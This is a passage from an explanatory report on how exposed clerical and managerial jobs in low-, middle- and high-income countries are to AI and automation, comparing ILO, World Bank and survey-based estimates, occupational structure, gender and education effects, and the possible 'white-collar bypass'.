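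The Atlas's use of an American task list, O*NET, adds further uncertainty. The list describes a manager with staff, budgets and reports, and the Atlas assumes that managers in low-income countries have the same tasks. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the list cannot cover much of the work people do informally or in locally specific ways.

### Estimates from before generative AI

Earlier researchers used workers' reports about their own jobs. Nii-Aponsah (2022), in *Automation exposure and implications in advanced and developing countries*, used PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, for 20 mostly rich countries and five upper-middle-income ones: Ecuador, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Peru and Turkey. Frey and Osborne had collected expert labels for 70 occupations. Nii-Aponsah estimated how these labels related to the tasks that surveyed workers in those occupations reported, then used the result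 to predict the automation risk for everyone else in the survey.

Survey respondents rated how often they do each task from 1 (never) to 5 (every day). In a logistic regression, each step up this scale multiplies the odds of being automatable by e^b, where b is the task's coefficient. Going from "never" to "every day" is four steps, so it multiplies the odds by e^(4b). The table applies this to Nii-Aponsah's estimates for all industries and countries together.

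| Task | Coefficient (b) | Odds if done every day, relative to never |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing people | −0.211 | 0.43 |
| Teaching people | −0.153 | 0.54 |
| Advising people | −0.152 | 0.54 |
| Planning other people's activities | −0.117 | 0.63 |
| Selling | +0.085 | 1.40 |
| Sharing information with co-workers | +0.191 | 2.15 |

The four tasks that lower the risk of automation are typical of management. Someone who does all of them every day has about 8% of the odds of automation of someone who never does any, if the two are otherwise alike. In the five middle-income countries, planning other people's work explained more of the variation in men's risk than any other task. For women, selling explained the most and planning the second most.

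This supports a gap between clerks and managers in those five countries, but the result relies on assumptions from rich countries. Nii-Aponsah applied the experts' labels for American occupations to every country, and assumed that each task affects the risk in the same way in rich and poorer countries. Only workers' reports of how often they do each task vary by country.

Nii-Aponsah's results by education can't be used to compare clerks with managers either, because the middle category runs from upper secondary school to a bachelor's degree and can include both an invoice clerk and her director. Workers in that category faced a higher average risk than those with the least schooling in four of the five countries, all but Turkey. In Peru, the figures were 42% and 19%. People with a master's degree or doctorate had the lowest risk in all five countries, but few people have these degrees.

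The older studies disagree about whether the overall risk of automation is higher in developing countries. Nii-Aponsah found an average risk of 46% in the five middle-income countries and 50% in the richer ones. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Future of Work in Developing Economies* reported the opposite pattern, using the World Bank's STEP surveys of more than 13,000 workers in ten countries. The share of jobs susceptible to automation ranged from 11% in Armenia to 42% in Ghana, compared with an average of 9% in an earlier study of OECD members.

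The findings conflict partly because an average risk and a share of susceptible jobs are different quantities. If ten workers each face a risk of 50%, the average is 50% and nobody is above 70%, the usual threshold for high risk. If five face 10% and five face 90%, the average is still 50%, but half are above the threshold. The risks in Nii-Aponsah's data cluster at the low and high ends, as in the second case. The countries also differ, since the STEP sample includes Ghana, Kenya and Laos, which are poorer than any of Nii-Aponsah's five.

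The STEP figures, like Nii-Aponsah's, are based on Frey and Osborne's judgements, so clerks started near the top of the ranking in both studies. According to the MIT Sloan Management Review article, however, jobs built on analysis or on dealing with people, such as financial advice and teaching, can also face a high risk, which would narrow the gap by raising managers' risk.

Both studies predate the spread of chatbots, so their percentages are mainly of historical interest, but their use of individual workers' answers is still relevant. Nii-Aponsah's method can give two clerks in the same office different risks if only one of them trains newcomers, whereas the ILO's index and the Atlas give both the same score.

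## Why does the gap affect many workers in some countries and few in others?

By Garg and colleagues' labels, the share of tasks exposed to automation is about 27 percentage points higher for clerks than for managers in both low-income and high-income countries. But the number of people affected depends on a country's occupational structure, the share of its workers in each occupation. Automating clerical work directly affects few people where one worker in a hundred is a clerk, and ten times as many in a workforce of the same size where one in ten is.

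### Shares and scores

A country's exposure is the average score of its workers:

E(c) = Σ s(j, c) × E(j, c)

Here s(j, c) is occupation j's share of the workers in country c, and E(j, c) is that occupation's exposure score there. The table applies the formula to three countries, using the ILO's 2025 scores averaged by major group, as Singulariki presents them. The Philippine shares come from the October 2019 national labour force survey, as Medina reported them for the news site Inquirer.net. The other two countries are invented, one with a workforce like that of a poor farming economy and the other with a workforce like that of a rich service economy.

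| Major group | Score | Low-income country (invented) | Philippines, 2019 | High-income country (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 0.36 | 2% | 11.3% | 8% |
| Professionals | 0.38 | 4% | 6.0% | 24% |
| Technicians and associate professionals | 0.34 | 2% | 3.9% | 16% |
| Clerical support workers | 0.54 | 1% | 6.4% | 9% |
| Service and sales workers | 0.26 | 17% | 18.6% | 17% |
| Skilled agricultural workers | 0.17 | 52% | 12.1% | 2% |
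| Craft workers | 0.17 | 8% | 7.6% | 9% |
| Plant and machine operators | 0.20 | 4% | 7.9% | 7% |
| Elementary occupations | 0.15 | 10% | 26.0% | 8% |
| National exposure | | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

This calculation uses the same exposure scores for every country, so clerks score 0.18 more than managers in all three. The gap raises national exposure by 0.18 times the clerks' share of workers. If clerks were only as exposed as managers, national exposure would fall by 0.016 in the high-income country, 0.012 in the Philippines and 0.002 in the low-income country.

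The Philippines has nearly twice as many managers as clerks, probably in part because many of its managers run small shops or other family businesses. In October 2015, 15.7% of Filipino workers belonged to a managerial group that included supervisors and "managing proprietors", according to the Philippine Statistics Authority's *Percent Distribution of Employed Persons by Major Occupation Group* (2022). Shop managers score higher for exposure than most managers, so the real gap in the Philippines may be smaller than 0.18.

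The difference in exposure between two countries, A and B, splits into two parts:

E(A) − E(B) = Σ (s_A − s_B) × (E_A + E_B)/2 + Σ (E_A − E_B) × (s_A + s_B)/2

The first sum, the share part, measures differences in the mix of jobs. The second, the score part, measures differences in how exposed the same job is. With the ILO's fixed scores, the score part is zero, so the whole 0.06 difference between the invented high-income country and the Philippines comes from shares. About two-thirds of it arises because the high-income country's share of professionals is 18 percentage points higher and its share of elementary workers is 18 points lower. Clerks contribute less because their shares differ by only 2.6 points.

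If every job in the Philippines were a tenth less exposed than the ILO's scores imply, the difference would grow to 0.09, of which 0.06 is the share part and 0.03 the score part. The score part may be much larger. Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, let scores vary with the tasks that workers report in surveys. They attribute about 78% of the variation between countries to tasks within occupations and 22% to occupational structure. Their index is based on abilities and separates clerks from managers poorly, so this split may not hold for automation potential. Still, their finding implies that totals calculated with fixed scores, including all those below, leave out a difference in tasks that probably lowers exposure in poorer countries.

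### How many jobs are at risk?

Average scores make countries look more alike than they are, because even a bricklayer's score of 0.09 adds something to the total. Most published figures are instead counts of workers whose occupations pass a threshold. In the ILO's 2023 study, Gmyrek and colleagues counted jobs with automation potential and jobs with augmentation potential. The World Bank (2026) gave newer figures when it launched its *World Development Report 2026*, which covers AI in developing countries.

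| Estimate | Poorer countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: automation potential | 0.4% of jobs (low-income countries only) | 5.5% |
| 2023: augmentation potential | 10.4% (low-income countries only) | 13.4% |
| 2026: at risk of automation | 4.5% (low- and middle-income countries) | 14.2% |
| 2026: productivity meaningfully boosted | 16.2% (low- and middle-income countries) | 18.7% |

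The share of jobs that could be automated is about fourteen times as high in rich countries as in poorer ones in the 2023 figures, and about three times as high in the 2026 figures. Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from the choice of countries. The World Bank's poorer group includes middle-income economies such as India, Brazil and the Philippines, which have many more office workers than Mali or Burundi.

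The threshold also changed. The World Bank took its classes from *Disruption without Dividend?*, by Gmyrek and colleagues. eTrade for all, a trade and development partnership, describes that paper as a background study for the World Bank's report. The paper counts levels 3 and 4 of the 2025 index, which start at a mean score of 0.5, whereas the 2023 study required more than 0.6. Accountants, for example, averaged 0.52 in 2023 and 0.51 in 2025, so they are counted only under the new threshold. Some other occupations, such as software developers, crossed the threshold because their scores rose.

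A fairer comparison uses the same levels for low-income countries alone, where Gmyrek and colleagues put less than 3% of workers in levels 3 and 4. The high-income figure of 14.2% is more than 4.7 times as high. The ratio of fourteen therefore depends on a strict threshold that few jobs outside clerical work could meet, and the ratio of three depends on averaging very poor countries with much richer ones.

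Estimates for the poorest countries vary with the data used, even when the scores are identical. In the ILO's statistical model, 11% of jobs in low-income countries fall into one of the four levels. The 2026 paper, which uses a different set of countries and another method for filling gaps, estimates about 15%. It also leaves out China, which would strongly affect any total for middle-income countries.

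Augmentation potential differs much less between rich and poor countries, because the jobs that have it exist everywhere. Drivers, shopkeepers and shop assistants make up much of levels 1 and 2. Shop assistants alone account for 6.7% of employment in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau, one of the poorest countries in West Africa.

### Where clerical jobs come from

The main reason few people in poor countries have automatable jobs is that many of them farm. A farm that feeds a household and sells the surplus at a market has no invoices to send and no payroll. Gmyrek and colleagues find minimal exposure in agriculture at every level of national income, so the larger the share of workers who farm, the lower the country's overall exposure.

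They also used survey records of about 1.4 million people to estimate how much a worker's sector matters. Their model gives the odds of having a job with automation potential rather than one with little or no exposure, holding sex, age, education and urban or rural location constant. The table converts their coefficients into multiples of a farm worker's odds.

| Sector | Odds of automation potential | Odds of augmentation potential |
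|---|---|---|
| Finance and business services | 117 | 178 |
| Transport and communications | 58 | 227 |
| Public administration | 54 | 90 |
| Commerce | 18 | 398 |
| Manufacturing | 11 | 30 |
| Construction | 7 | 5 |

The multiples are huge because almost nobody in farming has such a job, so comparisons between the other sectors are more informative. Workers in finance or business services have about ten times the odds of having one that factory workers with the same education do, and workers in public administration have about five times the odds. Commerce shows the opposite pattern. Its workers have very high odds of being in jobs with augmentation potential and modest odds of being in jobs with automation potential, because most of them sell things.

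Public administration is an especially important source of clerical jobs in poor countries, where the state is one of the few large employers. Ministries need clerks to keep registers and pay thousands of salaries even where there are no big private firms, so a country with a large civil service can have more clerks than its income would suggest. The government may not automate those jobs, though, since it has no competitors that might do so first.

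Countries where most people work in small firms have fewer clerks, even outside farming. According to the World Bank, almost 90% of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half are self-employed. A business hires a clerk only if it has enough paperwork to fill the job. If an invoice takes 15 minutes, a full-time clerk can handle 160 in a 40-hour week. A shop that sends 20 a week has five hours of invoicing, which the owner or a relative can do, so it employs no clerk.

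Garg and colleagues find that countries with more informal work have a smaller share of exposed tasks, but that technology would purely replace labour in a larger part of those tasks. The second pattern reverses when they compare countries with similar incomes. Replacement seems to make up more of the exposure in informal economies because they are poor, and poor countries' exposure comes mostly from simple software. Informality itself may slightly lower the share of exposed tasks in which technology replaces labour.

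Finance and other knowledge-intensive services employ few people in these economies but account for much of their growth. In Kenya, communications, professional services and finance contributed 2% of jobs and 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank. A technology that disrupted these sectors could do considerable damage to the economy, even though they add little to a national count of exposed jobs.

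Office services sold abroad weaken the link between a country's income and its number of clerks. A call centre in Manila that serves an American bank does clerical work that comes from outside the Philippine economy. Business process outsourcing, the industry that does such work for foreign companies, employs about 1.3 million people in the Philippines. The whole country had about 2.6 million clerks in 2015, although some outsourcing workers are programmers or accountants rather than clerks. Call centres alone employed half a million Filipinos in 2016, 53% of them women, according to the 2023 study by Gmyrek and colleagues. India has the other large call centre industry, and Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have positioned themselves as regional hubs.

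Software could do many of the tasks in outsourced clerical jobs, and the client who decides whether to use it is in a high-income country, where wages are higher and AI is already common. Local conditions that might slow automation at a Philippine bank therefore give less protection to a Philippine company that supplies an American bank. Employment records can show whether job losses have begun.

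### Who holds the exposed jobs?

Workers in levels 3 and 4 differ from the rest of the workforce, and they differ more in poorer countries. Gmyrek and colleagues report the following shares of workers in these levels.

| Country group | Workers | Share in levels 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| High-income | Women | 17% |
| High-income | Men | 11% |
| Upper-middle-income | Women | 10% |
| Upper-middle-income | Men | 6% |
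| Upper-middle-income | Aged 16–35 | 10.4% |
| Upper-middle-income | Aged 56–65 | 4.3% |
| Low-income | Women, and also men | Under 3% |
| Low-income | College graduates | 13.2% |

Women are more exposed mainly because of the occupations they work in. In the 2023 study, which used a stricter threshold, 3.7% of employed women worldwide had jobs with automation potential, compared with 1.4% of men. In the 2026 model, which compares women and men of the same age and education in the same sector, women still have about 2.4 times men's odds of holding a job that leans towards automation, but only 1.2 times their odds of holding one that leans towards augmentation. Within the same office, women may more often hold the clerical jobs.

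Garg and colleagues reach a similar result with scores that vary by country. Across 88 countries, women's jobs contain more tasks in which technology would replace labour than men's do, and most of the difference reflects where women work. In the ILO figures, the difference is small in low-income countries because so few people of either sex have clerical jobs there. It will probably widen as clerical jobs spread, if women continue to fill them.

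Age itself seems to matter less. In upper-middle-income countries, workers under 36 are more than twice as likely as those aged 56 to 65 to be in levels 3 and 4. In the model, which covers all the surveyed countries and holds education and sector constant, the youngest group's odds are only about 1.2 times the oldest group's. Younger people have spent longer in school and are more likely to work in offices, which probably explains much of the raw difference.

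Exposure rises steeply with education. People with primary education have about 7 times the odds of holding a job that leans towards automation that people with no schooling have. The odds are about 36 times as high for people with secondary education and 107 times as high for those with tertiary education. Counting all four levels of exposure, 32.5% of college graduates in low-income countries have exposed jobs, compared with 37.7% in high-income countries. This gap of about 5 points is much smaller than the gap of about 17 points for all workers.

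Poor countries have low exposure largely because few of their workers have the education that leads to a desk job. Those who do have it work in much the same occupations as graduates elsewhere. Each education group adds its share of workers multiplied by its exposure to the national total. In a country where 5% of workers are graduates with an exposure of 32.5%, graduates add 1.6 percentage points. Where 40% are graduates with an exposure of 37.7%, they add 15.1 points.

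Clerks in poorer countries are seldom poor by local standards, and exposure there can rise steeply with living standards. In Senegal, 30% of workers in the richest fifth of households have jobs in one of the four exposure levels, compared with 6% in the poorest fifth. Exposure rises much less steeply in Chile, where rich and poor households have more similar occupations.

Automation in such countries could therefore narrow inequality in an unwelcome way, by moving some people in the middle and upper part of the distribution down without raising anyone at the bottom. Gmyrek and colleagues think AI could also widen inequality by making better-off people's jobs more productive. They caution that later changes in wages and prices could alter both effects.

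### Will the office jobs arrive?

Counts of exposed jobs cover only existing jobs, but for poor countries Gmyrek and colleagues worry more about jobs that may never appear. In what they call the "white-collar bypass", firms in a growing economy may use software for paperwork and never hire clerks. A 2023 ILO comparison showed that richer countries have a smaller share of workers in elementary occupations and a larger share who are clerks, technicians, professionals and managers, so a country that grows richer would normally expect to gain office jobs. Gmyrek and colleagues argue that in today's rich countries, clerical jobs brought many women into paid work and gave young people a first step towards better positions.

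They compare this with premature deindustrialisation, the tendency in recent decades for factory employment to peak at lower incomes and a lower share of workers than it did in the first countries to industrialise.

A bypass would be hard to see in ordinary statistics. For example, a country might normally grow from 10 million workers, 1% of them clerks, to 15 million workers, 6% of them clerks. The number of clerks would rise from 100,000 to 900,000. If AI held the clerical share at 3%, the number would still rise, to 450,000. Yearly reports would show clerical employment growing and nobody would lose a job, but the country would have 450,000 fewer clerical jobs than it would have had without AI.

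Labour law could add to the effect. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, argues that tying benefits to formal jobs makes hiring expensive, so employers hire informally or not at all. Such a firm has a reason to keep its existing clerks, whom the law protects, and to buy software instead of filling the next vacancy. The loss would fall mainly on newcomers, which matters most in countries such as those of the Middle East and North Africa where youth unemployment already exceeds 25%.

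The argument starts from a weak assumption, that poor countries will follow the path suggested by the ILO's chart. The chart compares countries at different incomes in the same period, and poor countries need not develop along the same path. In many of them, workers who leave farming go mainly into low-value services (Shaffer, 2024). Someone who leaves a farm to sell phone credit or drive a motorcycle taxi would probably not have become a payroll clerk otherwise. If office jobs were growing slowly anyway, AI can explain only part of their absence.

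Evidence from middle-income countries is more favourable to the premise. According to the Philippine Statistics Authority's *Percentage Distribution of Employed Persons by Major Occupation Group* (2022), clerks made up 5.5% of Filipino workers in October 2011 and 6.5% in October 2015, a rise from about 2.1 million to 2.6 million people. The share was 6.4% in 2019, so it had stopped rising before generative AI arrived. The World Bank finds that between 2012 and 2023 the sectors most exposed to AI gained employment share in low- and middle-income countries, while the least exposed lost it.

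The World Bank's finding that the exposed sectors were growing is better evidence that office work was expanding, which the argument depends on, than evidence of what AI will do to that work. Nearly all of the period it covers came before companies used generative AI widely, and a growing sector can hire programmers and sales staff while its clerical share falls. The growth is therefore not strong evidence against the bypass.

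The United States built up a large clerical workforce before computers began to take over routine office work, whereas a country expanding its offices now can buy accounting software from the start. This supports the idea that such countries may bypass large-scale clerical employment, but generative AI would be a smaller part of the reason, since ordinary software accounts for most of billing clerks' exposure in low-income countries.

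Office technology has also created clerical jobs. When cash machines spread through American banks in the 1990s, branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and demand for tellers grew. Tellers spent more time advising customers and less time counting cash. The same could happen where few people have bank accounts or insurance, because millions more could become customers if each one cost less to serve. The effect depends on people keeping some of the work, and current AI can do several of a clerk's tasks at once, while cash machines took over one of a teller's.

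Kenya's experience with mobile money suggests what a successful bypass might look like. M-Pesa, a service for sending and storing money by phone, let customers do without a bank branch. Gmyrek and colleagues note that it also created a network of 110,000 agents, 40 times the number of cash machines in the country. They also cite studies that link the arrival of mobile internet in Rwanda, and of faster internet in 12 African countries, to higher employment. These technologies are an imperfect guide to the effects of generative AI because they mainly connected people to one another and to markets, whereas generative AI can also do office work itself.

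The bypass of clerical jobs is most plausible in middle-income countries where office employment was already growing, such as the Philippines, and in fast-growing service sectors like Kenya's. It is a weaker explanation for the poorest countries, where perhaps one worker in a hundred is a clerk and the alternative to farming is usually petty trade. Women have the most at stake in both groups of countries. Work as a mobile money agent can replace the income that bank branches would have provided, but it does not offer the salaried job, with a chance of promotion to supervisor, through which many women in richer countries entered the workforce.

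## Do clerks and managers do the same work in poorer countries?

The ILO's counts of exposed jobs assume that an invoice clerk in Ghana does the same tasks as one in Poland. If the clerk in Ghana writes bills by hand and delivers them on foot, software can do less of her work than her job title suggests. Researchers survey workers to measure an occupation's task content, meaning the work people in it actually do. These surveys suggest that managers' jobs differ more between rich and poorer countries than clerks' jobs do. Managers in poorer countries do less analytical work, which lowers their exposure to AI, and probably more routine work, which raises their exposure to ordinary software.

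### Two surveys that do not quite match

Most of the evidence comes from PIAAC and STEP, the OECD and World Bank surveys behind the older estimates of automation risk. Neither survey covers the full range of incomes, so *Technology and the Task Content of Jobs across the Development Spectrum* (Caunedo, Keller and Shin, 2022) combines them for 42 countries. In its sample, the poorest PIAAC country is Ecuador, with 20% of American income per person, and the STEP countries range from Ghana, with 8%, to North Macedonia, with 26%.

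Interviewers in the two surveys ask about similar tasks but record the answers differently. The examples below come from a comparison by Lewandowski and colleagues.

| Task | Answers in PIAAC | Answers in STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in forms | Five steps, from "never" to "every day" | Yes or no |
| Using spreadsheets | Five steps | Yes or no |
| Reading specialist material | How often people read professional journals, in five steps | Whether they read reports, yes or no |
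| Physical work | How often they work physically for a long period, in five steps | How demanding the work is, from 1 to 10 |
| Planning one's own time | Five steps | No question |

A clerk who fills in forms every day and a driver who fills in one a month both answer "yes" in STEP, but their answers would be two steps apart on PIAAC's scale. Stretching one scale to fit the other does not solve the problem, because people given a longer scale may favour its extremes.

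Many STEP respondents also did not answer questions about reading. On average, 38% of these answers are missing in STEP countries, with 63% missing in Ghana and 56% in Sri Lanka, compared with under 1% in PIAAC. The missing answers are especially important for comparing clerks and managers because reading is a large part of what distinguishes office jobs from one another.

STEP covers only urban areas, so researchers drop farmers from both surveys. This matters little for clerks and managers, although those in provincial towns and villages may work with less equipment than the people STEP interviewed. If so, the surveys understate how much clerks' and managers' work differs between rich and poorer countries.

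### Predicting tasks from computer use

Both surveys contain the same questions about computer use at work, with the same answer scale, and almost everyone answered them. Caunedo and colleagues used these questions as a bridge. They sorted 21 PIAAC questions into seven groups, such as reading, thinking creatively, and guiding or coaching others. For each group of tasks and each broad occupation, they then estimated how the PIAAC answers rise or fall with computer use. For reading, the equation is

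R(o, c) = α(o) + β(o) × U(o, c)

where R is the reading score of occupation o in country c, U is its computer use, and α and β are numbers estimated from the PIAAC countries. Suppose that α is 1.5 and β is 0.5 for clerks. In a STEP country where clerks' computer use averages 4, their predicted reading score is 3.5, and in one where it averages 2, the score is 2.5. Finally, the researchers combined the seven groups into the five task types of Autor, Levy and Murnane.

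The weakness of this method is that clerks' scores in two STEP countries can differ only because of computer use. If clerks in Ghana read as much on paper as clerks elsewhere read on screen, their reading score still comes out lower. Caunedo and colleagues offer some reassurance, since their predictions correlate strongly with the raw STEP answers, except for manual work. Predicted task content also varies with national income across the STEP countries much as measured content does across the PIAAC countries.

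An earlier study of 47 countries by Lewandowski, Park and others, *Explaining Differences in Routine and Nonroutine Work* (2019), used a different method. It used the survey questions and cut-off points that brought American workers' answers closest to O*NET's descriptions of the same occupations. Caunedo and colleagues object that O*NET relies mostly on experts while the surveys rely on workers, and that any choice of cut-off is arbitrary. They add that the 2019 study used national income to adjust the task scores, which is awkward when the aim is to find out how those scores vary with national income. Both methods assume part of the answer, but different parts, so a finding that holds under both is more credible than one that depends on either.

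The questions are also narrower than the names of the task types suggest. Gmyrek and colleagues reuse the bridge in *Disruption without Dividend?* and list the questions behind each type. In PIAAC, "routine cognitive" work is measured by how seldom people plan their own activities or organise their own time, and "routine manual" work by how often they work physically for long periods. "Analytical" work combines eight questions about reading with one about problems that take at least half an hour to think through. None of the questions covers how much time a clerk spends copying figures from one document to another.

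### How much the same job changes with income

Caunedo and colleagues measure each task type in standard deviations across American occupations. They then calculate how a country's average changes when its income per person is one log point higher, or about 2.7 times as high. They separate the change due to different tasks within the same occupation from the change due to a different mix of occupations.

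The last column of the table applies the within-occupation estimates to the United States and Ghana. American income per person is 12.5 times Ghana's, a difference of about 2.5 log points. The column's figures are what the general pattern implies for two countries that far apart in income, not what Ghanaian workers reported.

| Task type | Within occupations | Mix of occupations | Implied American lead over Ghana within occupations |
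|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytical | +0.27 | +0.19 | +0.67 |
| Non-routine interpersonal | +0.32 | +0.19 | +0.80 |
| Routine cognitive | −0.07 | −0.13 | −0.17 |
| Routine manual | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.66 |

Workers in poorer countries do less analytical and interpersonal work than people with the same job title in richer ones, and more routine manual work. For these three kinds of task, differences within occupations account for more of the gap between countries than differences in the mix of occupations. For routine cognitive work, the estimated difference within occupations is too small to distinguish from zero.

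These figures are averages across all occupations outside farming. When Caunedo and colleagues compared each occupation in the poorest and richest quarters of countries, they found the largest differences among managers, professionals and technicians. These occupations involve the least routine work in every group of countries, but they involve more of it in poorer countries than in rich ones, and this gap is larger than for other occupations, including clerks.

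Clerks do more routine work than managers in poorer countries too, but the gap is narrower. Suppose clerks score 1.2 standard deviations higher than managers on routine work in a rich country. If managers in a poorer country score 0.5 higher than managers in the rich country, and clerks score 0.1 higher than their counterparts, the gap in the poorer country is 0.8.

The 47-country study finds a similar pattern using a single measure, routine task intensity, which is the routine cognitive score minus the average of the analytical and interpersonal scores. This measure falls as national income rises in high-skill occupations, which include managers, but not in middle-skill ones, which include clerks. Under both methods of matching the surveys, managers' work changes with national income and clerks' work changes little on this measure.

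A manager's routine task intensity can rise even if she does no more routine work. If her routine score is 0 and her analytical and interpersonal scores both fall from 1.0 to 0.4, the measure rises from −1.0 to −0.4. Caunedo and colleagues find that poorer countries' high routine intensity comes at least as much from a lack of non-routine work as from extra routine work. This matters for automation because accounting software can't take over more of a manager's work just because she does less analysis.

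Part of the difference among managers may also come from the mix of jobs counted as managerial. Caunedo and colleagues compare broad major groups of occupations. If shop managers make up more of the managerial group in poorer countries, the average manager there will do less analytical work, even if each kind of manager does the same work everywhere. But they found similar results when they predicted tasks for narrower groups of occupations, so the mix of jobs is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

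*Technology and the Task Content of Jobs*, a draft by Caunedo and colleagues revised in May 2021, put the within-occupation effect of income at 0.13 for analytical work and 0.11 for interpersonal work, less than half the later figures. In that draft, the mix of occupations mattered more than differences within them. It also described jobs in developing countries as slightly less physically routine than the same jobs in rich countries, the opposite of the later conclusion. Both versions show less analytical and interpersonal work in developing countries, but the finding of more routine work there depends more on method.

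### Why a job title might cover different work

The 2021 draft also contains a sketch of why task content might differ. Firms can organise the same occupation in several ways, some of which rely more on analysis and others more on manual work. They choose the way that suits the workers they can hire. In the model,

A/M = k × (a/m)^(ω/(ω−σ))

where A/M is the ratio of analytical to manual work in the job, and a/m is how good its workers are at analysis relative to manual work. The number ω describes the trade-off between available methods, σ describes how easily one kind of work can stand in for the other, and k is a constant.

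Suppose ω is 2 and σ is 0.5, so the exponent is 4/3. If workers' relative skill at analysis is half that of workers in the same occupation elsewhere, the ratio of analytical to manual work falls to 40% of its level there, because staff are less skilled and firms also adapt their methods. If the two kinds of work are hard to substitute for each other, with σ at −1, the exponent is 2/3 and the ratio falls only to 63%.

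Caunedo and colleagues have not estimated this model, and it leaves out simpler causes such as the price of computers. But it suggests why a manager's work could change within a generation. As schooling improves, firms would have reason to adopt methods that use more analysis, and exposure to AI would rise even if no one changed occupation.

### An AI index for each country

Lewandowski and colleagues measured AI exposure itself country by country. They started from Felten, Raj and Seamans's index, which scores how closely AI relates to the abilities a job needs, and adapted it to what individual workers report. They first estimated how American workers' answers to 18 PIAAC questions predict the importance of each ability in their occupation. They kept 35 of the 52 abilities and applied the estimated weights to workers in other countries:

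AIE = (1/Y) × Σ A(j) × [Σ β(j, n) × Q(n)]

Here Q(n) is the worker's answer to question n, β(j, n) is the weight of that answer in predicting ability j, A(j) is how closely AI relates to ability j, and Y is the number of abilities relevant to the occupation. Across American occupations, the result has a correlation of 0.91 with the original index.

Oral expression is one example of how the weights work, and AI's relation to this ability is 0.64. Using email every day adds 0.188 to the prediction for it, and planning one's own activities every day adds 0.250. A clerk who does both gets 0.64 × 0.438 = 0.28 from this ability, before the division by Y. A clerk who plans her day but has no email gets 0.16. The original index would give both clerks the same score because they have the same occupation.

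The survey data cover 53 countries, including China, for which the researchers used a separate urban survey. They predicted exposure for another 55 from national figures such as income, schooling and internet use, but did not extend the predictions to countries poorer than Kenya was in the early 2010s. None of the 53 surveyed countries is in the World Bank's low-income group today, so the "low-income" results mostly describe countries such as Ghana, Kenya and Laos, which are now lower-middle-income, and provide little information about countries such as Mali or Burundi.

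Workers in the poorest countries covered score about 0.8 US standard deviations lower on exposure than those in high-income countries. On the original index, which reflects only the mix of jobs, their gap with the United States is about 0.5. Differences in tasks within occupations account for 78% of the variation between countries, and differences in occupational structure account for 22%. The 22% combines 31% from occupational structure alone with an interaction between the two that subtracts 9 points. The interaction is negative because managers, professionals and technicians in poorer countries are both less exposed and less common.

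These two sets of figures measure different things. A shortfall of 0.5 out of 0.8 suggests that the mix of jobs accounts for more than half of the difference at the bottom of the range. The 78% also covers differences among richer countries, where the mix of jobs is more alike and tasks explain more of the remaining difference, so it doesn't measure the share of the gap between any one poor country and the United States.

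Managers' exposure rises clearly with national income. Exposure varies more between countries for managers, professionals and technicians than for any other groups, and Lewandowski and colleagues attribute this to differences in computer use, technology and skills. Exposure scores that are the same for every country therefore overstate how relevant AI is to managers' work in poorer countries.

Clerks are the most exposed group at every income level. Their exposure changes little over most of the income range, then rises sharply in the richest countries, particularly in Scandinavia. Managers' exposure falls more steeply as countries get poorer, so the gap between clerks and managers on this index is wider in poorer countries than in most rich ones.

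Computer use correlates most strongly with these differences. It accounts for 24% to 45% of the variation between countries, depending on the other variables in the model, compared with about 19% for the mix of occupations and 17% for education, literacy and other personal characteristics. An increase in the share of workers who use computers from China's 58% to the American 75% is associated with a rise in exposure of 0.10, or 0.14 among clerical, service and sales workers.

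Part of this link comes from how the researchers built the index. The 18 questions include some on email and spreadsheets, and email use helps to predict most of the 35 abilities, so workers who use computers would score higher even if the rest of their work were the same. The scores are also less precise for STEP countries. When Lewandowski and colleagues recalculated exposure using only the questions and answers available in STEP, the new country ranking had a correlation of only 0.69 with the ranking based on fuller information.

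Another problem is that the STEP interviews date from 2012 to 2014. In 13 high-income countries with two rounds of PIAAC, average exposure rose between the early 2010s and the early 2020s everywhere except Hungary, mainly because tasks changed within occupations. Exposure tended to rise more in countries where it started lower. If the same happened in Ghana or Sri Lanka, managers there are now closer to managers in rich countries than the survey scores suggest.

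### Clerks who still handle paper

Gmyrek and colleagues linked the two surveys to the ILO's exposure scores for 46 countries. At each exposure level, workers in high-income countries use computers more, do more analytical and interpersonal work, and do less physical routine work than those in middle-income countries. Jobs become more analytical from exposure level 1 to level 3 in high-income countries, but this changes fairly little in middle-income ones.

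At level 4, which contains many clerical jobs, computer use dips and physical routine work increases. Gmyrek and colleagues suggest that clerks handle documents and help to organise events, tasks that require someone to be present. Generative AI cannot file paper invoices or carry them between offices, although an employer could remove much of this work by keeping the records on a computer.

This pattern may partly result from coarse data. Most of the 46 countries record occupations only in broad two-digit groups, so the researchers had to give every job in a group the same task scores. Invoice clerks, who are at level 4, therefore share their scores with stock clerks, who move goods around warehouses. In the seven countries with detailed codes, computer use rises with exposure, and physical routine work is lowest in the most exposed jobs. But all seven are high-income countries, so we cannot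 tell whether clerks in poorer countries handle more paper or only share a code with people who do.

Gmyrek and colleagues then adjusted the ILO scores for task content. They fitted the equation

E = f₁(computer use) + f₂(routine manual) + f₃(analytical) + f₄(interpersonal)

where E is the ILO's score for a two-digit occupation and each f is a curve estimated from all 46 countries together. They used the result to predict a new score for each occupation in each country, and averaged these scores by employment. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell well down the ranking of countries, while Japan and Singapore rose. The link between average exposure and national income also became much stronger.

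For Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka, this adjustment uses less information than its four terms suggest. STEP covers all three countries, and Gmyrek and colleagues predicted the last three task measures there from computer use, using the same equation for all workers. All four terms are therefore functions of computer use, and so is the adjusted score. The drop shows that office workers in these countries used computers less a decade ago, but it is not separate evidence that they did less analysis.

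The adjusted scores are also national averages. The adjustment changes only an occupation's mean score, but its ILO level also depends on the spread of its task scores. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore did not change any occupation's level, so the adjustment does not show how many clerks in Ghana would still count as level 4.

### A wider gap for AI, a narrower one for older software

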